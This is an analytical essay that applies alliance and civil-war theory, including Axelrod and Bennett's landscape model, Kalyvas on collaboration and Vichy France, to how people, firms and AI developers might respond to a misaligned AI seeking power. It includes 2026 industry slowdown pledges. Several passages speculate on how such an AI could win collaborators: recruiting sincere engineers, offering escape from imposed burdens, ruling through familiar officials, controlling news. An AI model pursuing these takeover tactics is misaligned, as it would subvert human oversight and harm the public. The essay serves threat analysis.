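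Even if the reply is correct, such people can still do harm. A sincere engineer can help the AI as much as one who takes a bribe, just as a company can help it by adopting a misaligned system without knowing that it is misaligned. There may also be many more sincere engineers than bribed ones.

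## How firms choose sides

Companies form alliances against one another too. Waltz compared states with firms but didn't test the comparison. In one case, researchers applied the same model to both. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett published the model in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993) to explain how nations line up for war. In *Agent-Based Modeling as a Bridge Between Disciplines*, Axelrod (2006) recalls that two economists at his university's business school and their graduate student immediately suggested trying it on computer companies after hearing him present it.

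### Landscape theory

The model gives each actor a size and each pair of actors a propensity, which is positive if the two tend to cooperate and negative if they tend to conflict. Every actor belongs to one of two camps. Its frustration is the sum, over everyone in the opposite camp, of their size multiplied by their propensity with it:

*F*ᵢ = Σ *s*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ, for every *j* in the other camp.

Being in a different camp from a large friend therefore raises an actor's frustration, while being in a different camp from a large enemy lowers it. Actors move one at a time and don't plan beyond the current move. Each changes camp only if that lowers its own frustration.

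The energy of an arrangement is the sum of *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ over all pairs in different camps. Since propensities are mutual, any move that lowers the mover's frustration also lowers the energy, so the actors cannot return to an earlier arrangement. They stop at a local minimum, where no single move would lower the energy. The theory's name comes from picturing energy as height in a landscape, where the actors move downhill into a valley that may not be the deepest one.

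Suppose A has size 3, B has size 2 and C has size 1. A and B are hostile, with a propensity of −1. C gets on with both, but better with B (+2) than with A (+1). Multiplying each pair's two sizes by its propensity gives −6 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 4 for B and C.

| Camps | Pairs in different camps | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| All together | none | 0 |
| A against B and C | A–B, A–C | −6 + 3 = −3 |
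| B against A and C | A–B, B–C | −6 + 4 = −2 |
| C against A and B | A–C, B–C | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The model predicts that B and C will unite against A. If C starts in A's camp, its frustration is 2 × 2 = 4 because it is separated from B. Joining B would separate it from A instead and lower its frustration to 3 × 1 = 3, so C moves.

In this model, a small actor C that liked A and B equally would join A, because A is larger. If C disliked them equally, it would join B against A for the same reason. Walt's theory is similar in that he thought power alarms a state mainly when whoever holds it seems hostile.

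With three actors, every arrangement is one move away from every other, so only the one with the lowest energy is stable. Four actors can get stuck in a worse one. Suppose all four are of size 1, A and B are close friends (+3), C and D are close friends (+3), and every other pair is on mildly good terms (+1). The four would be best off together, with an energy of 0. But if they start as two pairs, with an energy of 4, A will not cross over alone, because it would gain C and D, worth 2, and lose B, worth 3. The other three face the same choice, so the pairs stay apart, although all four would gain if one pair moved together.

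### Seventeen nations and a war

Axelrod and Bennett tested the model on the seventeen European nations involved in the Second World War. They measured size with an index of population, industry and military strength. They calculated each pair's propensity from five factors: ethnic conflict, religion, border disputes, type of government and recent wars. The data were for 1936, three years before the fighting began.

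Seventeen countries can form two camps in 65,536 ways, but only two of these arrangements were local minima in the model. One put every country except Poland and Portugal on the side it ended up on. The other set the Soviet Union against most of Europe. Axelrod and Bennett calculated the energy of every arrangement rather than simulating the moves. According to *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions*, a simulation would always end at one of the two minima, and the starting position would influence which one.

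Only 154 of the 65,536 arrangements have two or fewer countries out of place. Two random guesses would include one this good about once in 200 tries, so the result was probably not luck. The model also gives beliefs more weight than Walt did, because religion and type of government count as much as border disputes. But one good fit is not enough to tell which of the five facts produced it.

Portugal was neutral, which the model does not allow. In *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, Hatamian found that either adding a neutral camp or accounting for the physical distance between countries was enough to move Portugal out of the Axis. A two-camp model of people facing an AI would likewise wrongly assign a side to everyone who was still waiting to choose one.

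### Nine computer companies

Unix is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. AT&T developed it and licensed it to other companies, which sold incompatible versions. In 1987 AT&T agreed to produce a unified version with Sun Microsystems, a fast-growing maker of powerful desktop computers for engineers. Other manufacturers feared that Sun would get each new release first. In May 1988 seven of them, including IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and Apollo, founded the Open Software Foundation to write a rival version. AT&T and Sun formed their own alliance in response, Unix International.

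The foundation looks like a balancing coalition, since its members competed fiercely with each other but united against a partnership that threatened them all. IBM, the largest computer company, was a founder, so the other members had joined the strongest firm in the industry against one that controlled something they needed. This fits Walt's balance of threat much better than a balance of power.

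Axelrod, Bennett and the three business scholars studied how nine companies chose between the two alliances in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). They assumed that a firm wants a large alliance, because a widely adopted standard is worth more, but does not want its rivals to benefit, especially close ones. The value of an alliance to a firm is

*U* = (size of all partners) − *α*(size of partners that are rivals) − *β*(size of partners that are close rivals).

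They measured size mainly by share of the workstation market. They counted two firms as close rivals if both specialised in workstations or both made many kinds of computer, and as distant rivals if one was a specialist and the other a generalist.

All nine firms competed to some extent, so a distant rival adds 1 − *α* times its size to the value of an alliance, and a close rival adds 1 − *α* − *β* times its size. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 1. A specialist can join either an alliance of another specialist (a close rival) of size 30 and a generalist (a distant rival) of size 10, or one with only a generalist of size 20. The first is worth −15 + 5 = −10 to it and the second is worth 10, so it chooses the second, smaller alliance. If *β* were below 0.5, even close rivals would add value, and all the firms would end up supporting one standard.

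The predictions are Nash equilibria, arrangements in which no firm would gain by switching alone. The study found two. One wrongly separated AT&T from Sun. The other placed eight of the nine firms correctly but put IBM with AT&T and Sun. This is weaker evidence than the wartime result, because nine firms can divide in only 256 ways and two random guesses would match this result about 8% of the time.

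The formula may have got IBM wrong because it includes partners' sizes and rivalries but not the fear that AT&T would use its control of Unix to favour Sun. The model also takes the two alliances as given, so it can be used to work out which one a firm should prefer, but not why the manufacturers created the second.

Losing an ally's protection was also much less dangerous for these firms than for a faction in a civil war. In 1989 Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo, its partner in the foundation, and paid Apollo's shareholders for their stock. An Afghan faction that took over its ally would probably have killed or disarmed the ally's leaders. Firms can also write their alliances into contracts and sue members who break them, which eases the commitment problem that keeps armed factions apart. It was therefore less risky for Unix suppliers to wait before combining against a larger danger. The two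 camps began to cooperate in 1993, when Microsoft was about to release Windows NT, and their organisations merged the next year.

### What two successful tests can show

The physicist Serge Galam examined the model's mathematics in *Fragmentation versus Stability in Bimodal Coalitions* (1996). His most serious objection is that the model's output reduces to its input. For any way of dividing the actors, some set of propensities gives that division the lowest energy, so a correct answer tests the propensities rather than the theory. To assign seventeen countries to two sides, the model needs 136 propensities, one for each pair of countries.

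That would be fatal if Axelrod and Bennett had set each propensity separately to suit the outcome. They derived all the propensities from the same five facts, weighted equally, which left them much less freedom to fit the outcome. But they chose those facts after the war, when they knew who had fought whom. Their short reply, *Response to Galam's Comment* (1998), rests on how well the predictions matched reality.

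Galam also argued, most briefly in his *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998), that the model contains no true frustration. Physicists developed the concept of frustration for magnets whose parts cannot all settle into the arrangement they favour. Three equally hostile countries are frustrated in his sense because they can divide in three equally good ways and have no reason to stay in any of them. The wartime model settled into definite minima, so he concluded that most of Axelrod and Bennett's claims about instability did not follow from it. The dispute is partly about what "frustration" means. In the example of A, B and C, the only stable arrangement separates A from C, although they get on. Most people would call that frustrating, even if none of the three changes sides. But Galam is right that a model with one or two definite minima gives no reason to expect constant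 changes of side.

The two tests also relied on opposite assumptions about similarity. Nations with similar religions or governments were drawn together, whereas computer companies with similar products were kept apart because they wanted the same customers. The same equations worked for states and firms, but the assumptions about friends and enemies had to be replaced. An analyst who kept the assumptions used for states would have expected Sun to ally with Apollo, its closest rival.

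Two cases, chosen and modelled by overlapping teams, are too few to establish a general law of alliances, but they suggest that the method can work on any actors whose mutual interests researchers can measure in advance. Nobody has yet measured these interests for an AI system, which might have no fixed size and could misrepresent its propensities.

### Companies that build the possible threat

AI developers differ from all these actors because they build and profit from the systems that may become dangerous. They can oppose an AI takeover by slowing their work or guarding their systems. But they also see each other and foreign developers as threats, so a safety announcement may be a response to either of those or to AI. A developer is balancing, rather than passing the buck, if it makes a real sacrifice to reduce the danger from AI. If it would have done the same without that danger, it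 is competing.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is closer to ordinary competition than to buck-passing, because no other company was offering to pause in its place. The policy makes an exception for times when the company can be cautious with little risk of falling behind. That exception is least likely to apply in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

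A developer in this position is like one of the four friends who will not cross over alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four leading companies and that each one that slows down reduces the expected harm to every company by 5. A company that slows loses 4, plus another 6 in business if any of the others keeps racing. A company that slows alone gains 5 and loses 10, so it doesn't slow. If all four slow, each gains 20 and loses 4. If three slow, each of them gains 15 and loses 10, which is still worthwhile. The fourth gains the same 15 without slowing and takes some of their customers, so it has good reason to hold out even if it believes the danger is real.

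The three could answer by promising to slow only if all four do. The fourth would then lose everything by refusing, so it should agree. But if it didn't believe in the danger, it would refuse anyway and nobody would slow. The blog Tech Trenches made this complaint in June about an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog recalls calling it a pledge the company would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would never match it.

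### The September agreement

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all backed a slower pace within nine hours.

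This was the fastest the industry has produced anything like a balancing coalition, but most of it was statements, which are easy to make. The evaluators are more substantial, because a company that lets outsiders see its work gives up some secrecy, and because a promise to match is much more useful if somebody can check whether the other side has kept its own. Altman's pledge therefore dealt with part of the problem in the four-company example, but it covered the evaluators and not any particular reduction in speed.

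Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. They point out that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work.

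Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. In remarks reported by ETV Bharat on 15 September, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If the delay was as he described it, Meta had held back its own work as a precaution, which a pure buck-passer would leave to others. But a company that stays out of a joint slowdown gains customers from those who join. His refusal would look the same whether he thought the danger was small, thought each company could handle it alone, or hoped that others would slow down for him.

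Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also rejected the call. His company sells the chips that developers train their models on, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders. He may sincerely think a slowdown is a mistake, but he also has a commercial reason to oppose it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For example, if Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, it would lose nearly half its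 lead.

Amodei still opposes a halt. He thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The company is therefore responding to authoritarian states as well as to AI, and the two threats call for opposite policies. Walt found that Middle Eastern states paid more attention to each other than to the superpowers, and AI companies may likewise keep racing because a competitor seems a nearer threat than an AI takeover.

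UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred others. The company let smaller-scale research continue, which will recover part of the lost time.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. New Claude models went on sale on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares did. Investors already knew about the delay, because a filing of 26 October had listed it among the risks to the business. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk. The filing also warned that safety measures might reduce revenue. The shares rose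 15.9% on the day of the essay, but an index provider was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

This is the best example of balancing among the companies' actions, because Anthropic acted first and gave up some of its lead. Still, the step is small compared with the speed of the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI. Even if all work had stopped for six weeks, a company moving at double speed would still achieve about 77% more in a year than it did before.

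Firms can also compete by being cautious. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well. If both are right, competition spreads good practices but also speeds up the danger those practices are meant to control.

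### Asking the government to enforce a slowdown

Amodei also asked Congress to make the rules compulsory. He wants mandatory testing, evaluators inside every leading company, and limits on models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. At first, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

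Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours. They proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, notes that they did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. It also reports their argument that without shared rules, careful companies will lose to reckless ones.

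Great powers cannot make such requests, because they have no authority above them to ask. The requests could also be self-interested, since rules written by the leading companies may protect them from smaller competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking this protection. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching this debate and distrusts the industry. Whether the rules shield the leading companies will depend largely on which companies they cover, and Amodei leaves that decision to the regulator.

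Antitrust law also makes private balancing harder, because a court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down together as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The Unix companies could unite openly because they were offering customers a second product, but AI developers would be agreeing to offer less. A government that protects firms from one another can therefore also prevent them from combining against something else.

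### Employees who disagree with the race

Treating each company as a single actor hides much of what happened in 2026. In July, two months before Amodei's first essay, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development.

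Senior staff signed too, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both were helping to lead companies in the AI race while asking for a way to slow it. That is consistent if they believed that one company stopping on its own would achieve nothing. So an outsider could not have learned what they wanted from what their companies were building. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Kuran's work suggests why this could matter, since people who hide their doubts cannot know how many colleagues share them.

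Divisions appeared elsewhere too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. At Meta, Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, but the head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said publicly that people must not accept AI being put in control of society.

The signatories did not have to give anything up to sign the letter. They could have threatened to strike like the screenwriters, stopping work on automated research until their companies agreed on a pace, and the companies would have found it hard to replace several chief scientists quickly. Instead they asked the government to act, which left most of the sacrifice to others, although they may have thought a strike would only shift the work to a competitor whose staff had not joined.

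## How people choose under a power that controls their area

How people behave under an occupying army, or in a village that guerrillas visit at night, is the closest evidence there is of how civilians might respond to an AI that already had power over them. These people fear that a neighbour will report them to someone able to kill them, which the AI researchers who called for a slowdown in July 2026 did not have to fear when they signed their names.

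In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that which side civilians help depends mainly on who controls the place where they live, and much less on which side they prefer. He calls help given to any side, including rebels, "collaboration", and the word implies no blame. A farmer who pays a tax to guerrillas and keeps quiet about them is collaborating in this sense.

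### Collaboration follows control

Kalyvas separates what people do from what they want, because the two can differ in war. *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of Kalyvas's book, quotes an American officer's account of Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam. A farmer there might sit under a communist banner at midnight, playing the part of an outraged peasant, and vote in a government election the next morning. The local communist insurgents, the Vietcong, reported that 90% of the villagers actively supported the revolution. The village chief reported that more than 95% had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists, and both reports could have been accurate.

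When a new power takes control of a place, the people there usually shift their collaboration to it. In Peru, Shining Path guerrillas took over the Ene Valley in 1988 and posted men at both ends, and the population joined them. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined militias to fight the guerrillas.

Fear is the most obvious reason people cooperate with whoever controls their village, since the rulers can find and punish those who help the enemy. But Kalyvas lists six others. Control protects people from the other side's revenge. It lets the rulers hand out land or lower rents. It also lets them register everyone and notice strangers. Young men join the force that their brothers and neighbours have already joined. People also take local control as a sign of who will win the war. Finally, outsiders may treat everyone in a village as hostile because of who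 controls it, which leaves the villagers little choice but to stay with that side.

Kalyvas accepts that control and support reinforce each other, so an army may control a place partly because people there already support it. But he gives cases in which control clearly came first. During the Vietnam War the government forced many peasants off their land and into refugee camps. This turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers, yet the camps never became a security problem, and most refugees cooperated with the authorities who had moved them. Rebels also tend to be weak in cities, even those where they were popular before the war. When Greek communist guerrillas attacked Edessa, a town known for left-wing views, the inhabitants did not help them.

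Over time, people can also come to prefer the power that controls their area. In one Spanish town that the Nationalists held from the start of the civil war, the number of people who neglected their Easter duties fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937, mostly because people were afraid. But the next generation, whose parents had been divided between the two sides, was solidly Nationalist.

Kalyvas calls much of this evidence anecdotal, and somebody could probably find counterexamples in the dozens of wars he drew it from. The two things he compares also overlap, because he says a government controls an area if its troops and officials can move about safely day and night, which depends partly on whether the locals tell anyone where they are. The refugee camps and the cities are better evidence, because the people there sympathized with one side while the other side's army was stronger.

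If Kalyvas is right, the prediction that threatened actors balance is wrong for most civilians once the threatening power controls their area. They don't exactly bandwagon either, since many would cooperate just as readily with its enemy.

### What informers risk

An army fighting guerrillas has trouble telling them from everyone else. Civilians usually know who the guerrillas are, so both sides want informers. With good information, an army can use selective violence, punishing people for what they individually did. Without it, the army can only use indiscriminate violence, such as shelling a village because rebels are thought to be there. Kalyvas argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that armies use indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources. But it often backfires. If people are as likely to die whether or not they obey, they gain nothing by obeying and may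 go over to the other side if it can protect them.

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones by how much control each side has. To illustrate an informer's choice with invented numbers, suppose a villager gains 10 by informing the government, through a reward or by getting rid of a personal enemy, but loses 100 if the rebels find out and reach him. He informs if he thinks the chance of that is below 10%.

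Where the government is in full control, the chance that rebels will punish an informer might be 1%. Informing is safe, but the rebels' friends have fled or given up, so there is hardly anyone to report. Where the government is stronger but rebels still come at night, the chance might be 5%. Tips are safe enough to give, and they are worth having because some of the informer's neighbours are still helping the rebels. Where the two sides are equally strong, the chance might be 30%. Both armies badly want information, but nobody dares to provide it. The same reasoning applies, with the sides reversed, to people who inform the rebels.

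| Who controls the village | Informing the government | Informing the rebels | Expected violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Safe, with little to report | Very dangerous | Little selective violence |
| Government, mostly | Fairly safe and useful | Dangerous | Selective, by the government |
| Neither side | Dangerous | Dangerous | Little selective violence |
| Rebels, mostly | Dangerous | Fairly safe and useful | Selective, by the rebels |
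| Rebels, fully | Very dangerous | Safe, with little to report | Indiscriminate, by the government |

In the middle row, where the two sides are fighting hardest for control, Kalyvas expects villages to be fairly quiet, because neighbours who could denounce each other are all afraid to start. Most people would expect the killing to be worst there.

He tested this by reconstructing the killings in 61 villages in the Argolid, in southern Greece, during 1943 and 1944. Communist-led rebels were then fighting the German occupiers and the Greek units that served them. The pattern broadly matched his predictions. Some villages had less violence than he expected, apparently because people who had once declined to denounce their neighbours could count on not being denounced by them later. Others had more, because of revenge. Personal ties could override the incentives in either direction. The study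 also covers only one region, which is a narrow basis for a theory of all civil wars.

Vietnam provided a much larger test, because the American military had rated security in more than 10,000 hamlets every month in its Hamlet Evaluation System. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used these ratings to study where violence occurred. Vietcong selective violence was much more common in hamlets that the Vietcong mostly controlled than in hamlets that they fully controlled, that were contested, or that the government held. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily where Vietcong control was total. Contested hamlets were relatively quiet, as the theory predicts. The ratings came from one side in the war, which had reasons to report progress, but it is hard to see why that would produce this pattern.

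Selective violence still kills many innocent people, because informers lie. An American officer in Iraq complained that only one in a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out. Others found they had been drawn into family feuds over land, a cow or a marriage. In one Guatemalan town, the army's local agents staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on the walls so that the army would keep them in power and they could keep extorting money from their neighbours. Kalyvas therefore describes this violence as a joint product of armies that want information and civilians who want safety or see an opportunity. An AI that relied on human tips would attract the same sort of informers, most of whom would not care whether it took over the world.

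Later studies, however, found selective violence even in areas that the other side largely controlled. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas's 2012 review of this research, describes the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled. The paramilitaries had learned whom to target mostly from guerrillas who had changed sides. In the West Bank and Gaza, Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas largely held by Palestinian factions than in areas it partly controlled, and researchers attributed this to the quality of Israeli intelligence. A third study found that the South Vietnamese government also got information from contested and rebel areas, possibly because communities that provided it were bombed less. Kalyvas concludes that a side with overwhelming resources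 may not need local people to volunteer information. His zones describe a contest between fairly equal opponents, but a contest with a powerful AI might be less equal.

### More than two ways to respond

Villagers who pay taxes to both armies are hard to classify as either balancing or bandwagoning. The political scientist Roger Petersen, who studied resistance to Soviet and German rule in Eastern Europe, placed people on a scale instead.

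| Position | Role |
|---|---|
| +3 | Fighting in a mobile guerrilla unit |
| +2 | Belonging to a local armed group, or directly supporting one |
| +1 | Resisting without weapons or organisation, for example by painting slogans |
| 0 | Neutral |
| −1 | Helping the regime without weapons or organisation |
| −2 | Belonging to a local armed group that serves the regime |
| −3 | Fighting in the regime's mobile forces |

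The scale is useful because different mechanisms move people between different points on it. Petersen (2001), in the *Conclusions* to *Resistance and Rebellion*, identifies four that move people from neutrality to unarmed resistance. They are resentment, the approval of neighbours, dates or symbols that bring people together, and the belief that enough others are taking part to make it safe. Two more, the safety people expect from their own community and a sense of obligation to friends who have already joined, draw them into local armed groups. Another four keep these groups going. One is the threat of punishment for leaving, and the rest are habits of mind, such as wishful thinking and a reluctance to waste past sacrifices.

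Someone can therefore be angry enough to paint a slogan but never take up arms, because he has no close-knit group to join. Petersen derived his mechanisms from Lithuania, especially the first Soviet occupation of 1940 and 1941, and used them to ask why one community built a rebel organisation while its neighbour did not. His *Introduction* traces such differences to friendship groups, farming practices and religious norms, and says that everyday life largely determines whether a person becomes a rebel or a collaborator. An opinion poll about AI would measure none of these things. Two towns that hated an AI equally might respond differently if one had churches, clubs and trade unions and the other had commuters who barely knew each other.

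With ten mechanisms to choose from, an analyst can explain almost anything after the event, and Petersen offers them as a template rather than a way to calculate who will rebel. Still, the scale makes it harder to treat a farmer who grumbles and a farmer who plants bombs as two cases of balancing.

### Waiting as the usual response

Most people in most civil wars stay close to the middle of Petersen's scale. Kalyvas cites a rule of thumb that only about 5% of a population actively supports either side. A study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 estimated that strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7% of the population. In Lebanon, about 3% of the population belonged to a militia at some point in fifteen years of war, and fewer than 20% actively supported any faction. Kalyvas's highest figure comes from parts of El Salvador, where about a third of the peasants who had not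 fled supported the insurgents. These figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on what counted as active support.

In this theory's terms, most of the others were waiting, but they still had to act in the meantime. The Spanish village of Valdemora lay near the front in 1936, and troops from both sides camped in the hills and demanded food. The mayor collected an equal amount from every family and sent it up to them. Several people in the area refused such demands and were killed, and the villagers thought those people had thrown their lives away. The villagers wanted to help neither army, and supplying both was the closest they could get to that.

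Waiting may not be safe either. In *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Kalyvas and Kocher question the assumption that people who stay out of a rebellion avoid its dangers. They begin with Primo Levi's memory of trying to start a partisan band in the Italian mountains. He and his friends needed capable men, but were swamped by people looking for protection, a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes. If an army kills indiscriminately, a man may be safer with the rebels, who have weapons and lookouts, than at home. This weakens Olson's point that each person does best by letting others act, but only where the rebels can protect those who join them, and people under an AI might have no such group to join.

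People who wait to pick a side respond to news about who is winning. Russian peasants were more willing to work with the Germans while the Germans seemed to be succeeding, and turned to the partisans as that changed. By 1944, between 10% and 20% of the Soviet partisans were former collaborators. An AI could lose supporters in the same way after a visible defeat, if they still had another side to join and the AI didn't control the news.

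### How many people resisted or collaborated in occupied France

The German occupation of France is one of the best studied. Germany defeated France in June 1940 and occupied the north and the Atlantic coast. A French government at Vichy, led by Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, ran the south and collaborated with the Germans. In November 1942 the Germans occupied the south too, but left the Vichy government in office.

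The best-known estimate of active resistance comes from the historian Robert Paxton's *Vichy France* (1972). He counted the roughly 300,000 people the state later recognised as veterans of the Resistance and about 100,000 who had died in it, for a total of 400,000, or 2% of adults. He thought the total might reach two million, or 10%, if it included everyone willing to read an underground newspaper.

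The most detailed source on collaborators is a list of 95,314 people that French military intelligence had compiled by the end of the war. It covers members of fascist parties, German forces and paramilitary groups, as well as economic collaborators. Paxton's 2% figure implies that France had about 20 million adults, which would mean about 0.5% of them were on the list. Postwar courts looked into some 300,000 cases and punished about 100,000 people, roughly the same number as on the list.

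These figures suggest that active resisters outnumbered active collaborators by about four to one, but the comparison is unreliable. Official recognition as a resister required an application and evidence, so the count missed people who had hidden a fugitive and never mentioned it. It also included many who joined only in 1944, when Germany was losing. The list of collaborators leaves out most of the officials and policemen who carried out German demands as part of their jobs. Counting them, or the workers who made equipment for the German army, could make collaborators the larger group. On either definition, though, the great majority of French people neither actively resisted nor actively collaborated.

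Elsewhere the occupier had more active helpers than opponents. Kalyvas cites an estimate that Soviet collaborators were about twice as numerous as partisans, and notes that more Algerians fought for France than against it between 1954 and 1962. Many of the Soviet recruits were prisoners who would otherwise have starved, so these numbers are weak evidence of what they wanted.

A little evidence survives about what the French majority thought. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts they classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the Resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Anyone who suspected that censors were reading had good reason to sound hostile, so some of the 91% who did must have been hiding their views. But people could also have left the subject out, so the hostility was probably not all pretence.

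### Fear and the accident of location

In 1943 the Vichy government began conscripting young men to work in Germany. Many hid in the countryside, where some joined the Resistance. Others joined the Milice, the Vichy paramilitary force that hunted resisters, because its members were exempt from the draft. The historian Paul Jankowski found in court records that between a quarter and a third of the Milice recruits he studied had joined to escape the labour draft, some on the day their summons arrived. About 10% wanted the jobs and privileges, about 5% had given in to family or friends, and only about 5% had joined out of conviction. Most of the rest had several reasons.

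Kalyvas notes that young men who wanted to avoid the draft were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city and the Resistance if they lived in the country. Men with the same fear ended up shooting at each other because of where they lived. One recruit explained that the Milice let him stay near his family and his job, whereas the Resistance would have meant an uncertain life in the hills and possible reprisals against his relatives. Men on trial for serving in the Milice had good reason to play down their convictions, so the 5% figure for those who joined out of conviction is probably too low. But the summons that arrived that morning is still hard to dismiss as evidence that avoiding the draft was a motive.

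This is bandwagoning, but the threat behind it was much smaller than conquest or death. An AI could recruit people without terrifying them by offering a way out of something unpleasant that it or a government had imposed.

### Who governs an occupied country

It may also matter whether people take orders from the occupier or from their own countrymen. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (2014), Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller compared French municipalities just north of the demarcation line, under German administration, with others just south of it, under Vichy. If the line's exact position was arbitrary, places on either side should have been much alike before 1940, and any later difference would be due to who governed them. Ferwerda and Miller found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. Violent resistance was greater where the groups Vichy excluded were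 strong, so they think Vichy won over the groups it shared power with.

Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro disputed this, most fully in *Lines of Demarcation* (2016). They argue that the Germans drew the line to keep important railways on their own side, so its position was not arbitrary. Much of the Resistance's activity was railway sabotage, and the German zone may have had more attacks simply because it had more targets. Ferwerda and Miller answered an earlier version of this objection in *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines* (2015), reporting that their result held after they took the railways into account.

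The reply helps, but the finding is still plausible rather than secure. The study's original advantage was that nobody had to guess which other differences between the two sides of the line mattered. The reply doesn't restore that advantage, because the Germans placed the line deliberately and the two sides could differ in ways that nobody has measured. Vichy officials also worked in the northern zone under German supervision, so the two sides differed only in degree.

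If the finding is correct, fear alone cannot explain where people resisted, because the German administration was the more frightening of the two and met more resistance. An AI might then face less opposition if it left presidents, mayors and police chiefs in place and worked through them. People who would fight an AI might obey a familiar official, particularly one from their own party.

### Loyalty to a trusted leader

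In *Heroes and Villains* (2023), Julia Cagé and three colleagues looked for the effect of loyalty. Pétain had become famous in 1916 for defending Verdun against the Germans. The French army rotated its regiments through the battle, and 53% of its line regiments served there while he was in command. Each regiment recruited from a particular area, so the rotation gave some places but not others a personal connection to Pétain, for reasons unrelated to their politics.

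Using the intelligence list, Cagé and her colleagues found that places whose regiments had served under Pétain produced 7% more collaborators a quarter of a century later. The increase was similar for joining a fascist party, fighting for Germany and collaborating economically. These places had also moved toward right-wing parties between the wars. Cagé and her colleagues think that veterans who admired Pétain spread his authoritarian values at home, and that the veterans' reputation as heroes made those values respectable.

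This evidence is stronger than the comparison across the demarcation line, because a rotation schedule is much less likely than a border to coincide with other relevant differences. But the effect is small. If about 48 in every 10,000 adults were on the list, a 7% increase is about three more people per 10,000. Loyalty to Pétain may have had more influence on the millions who did nothing, but no list recorded them.

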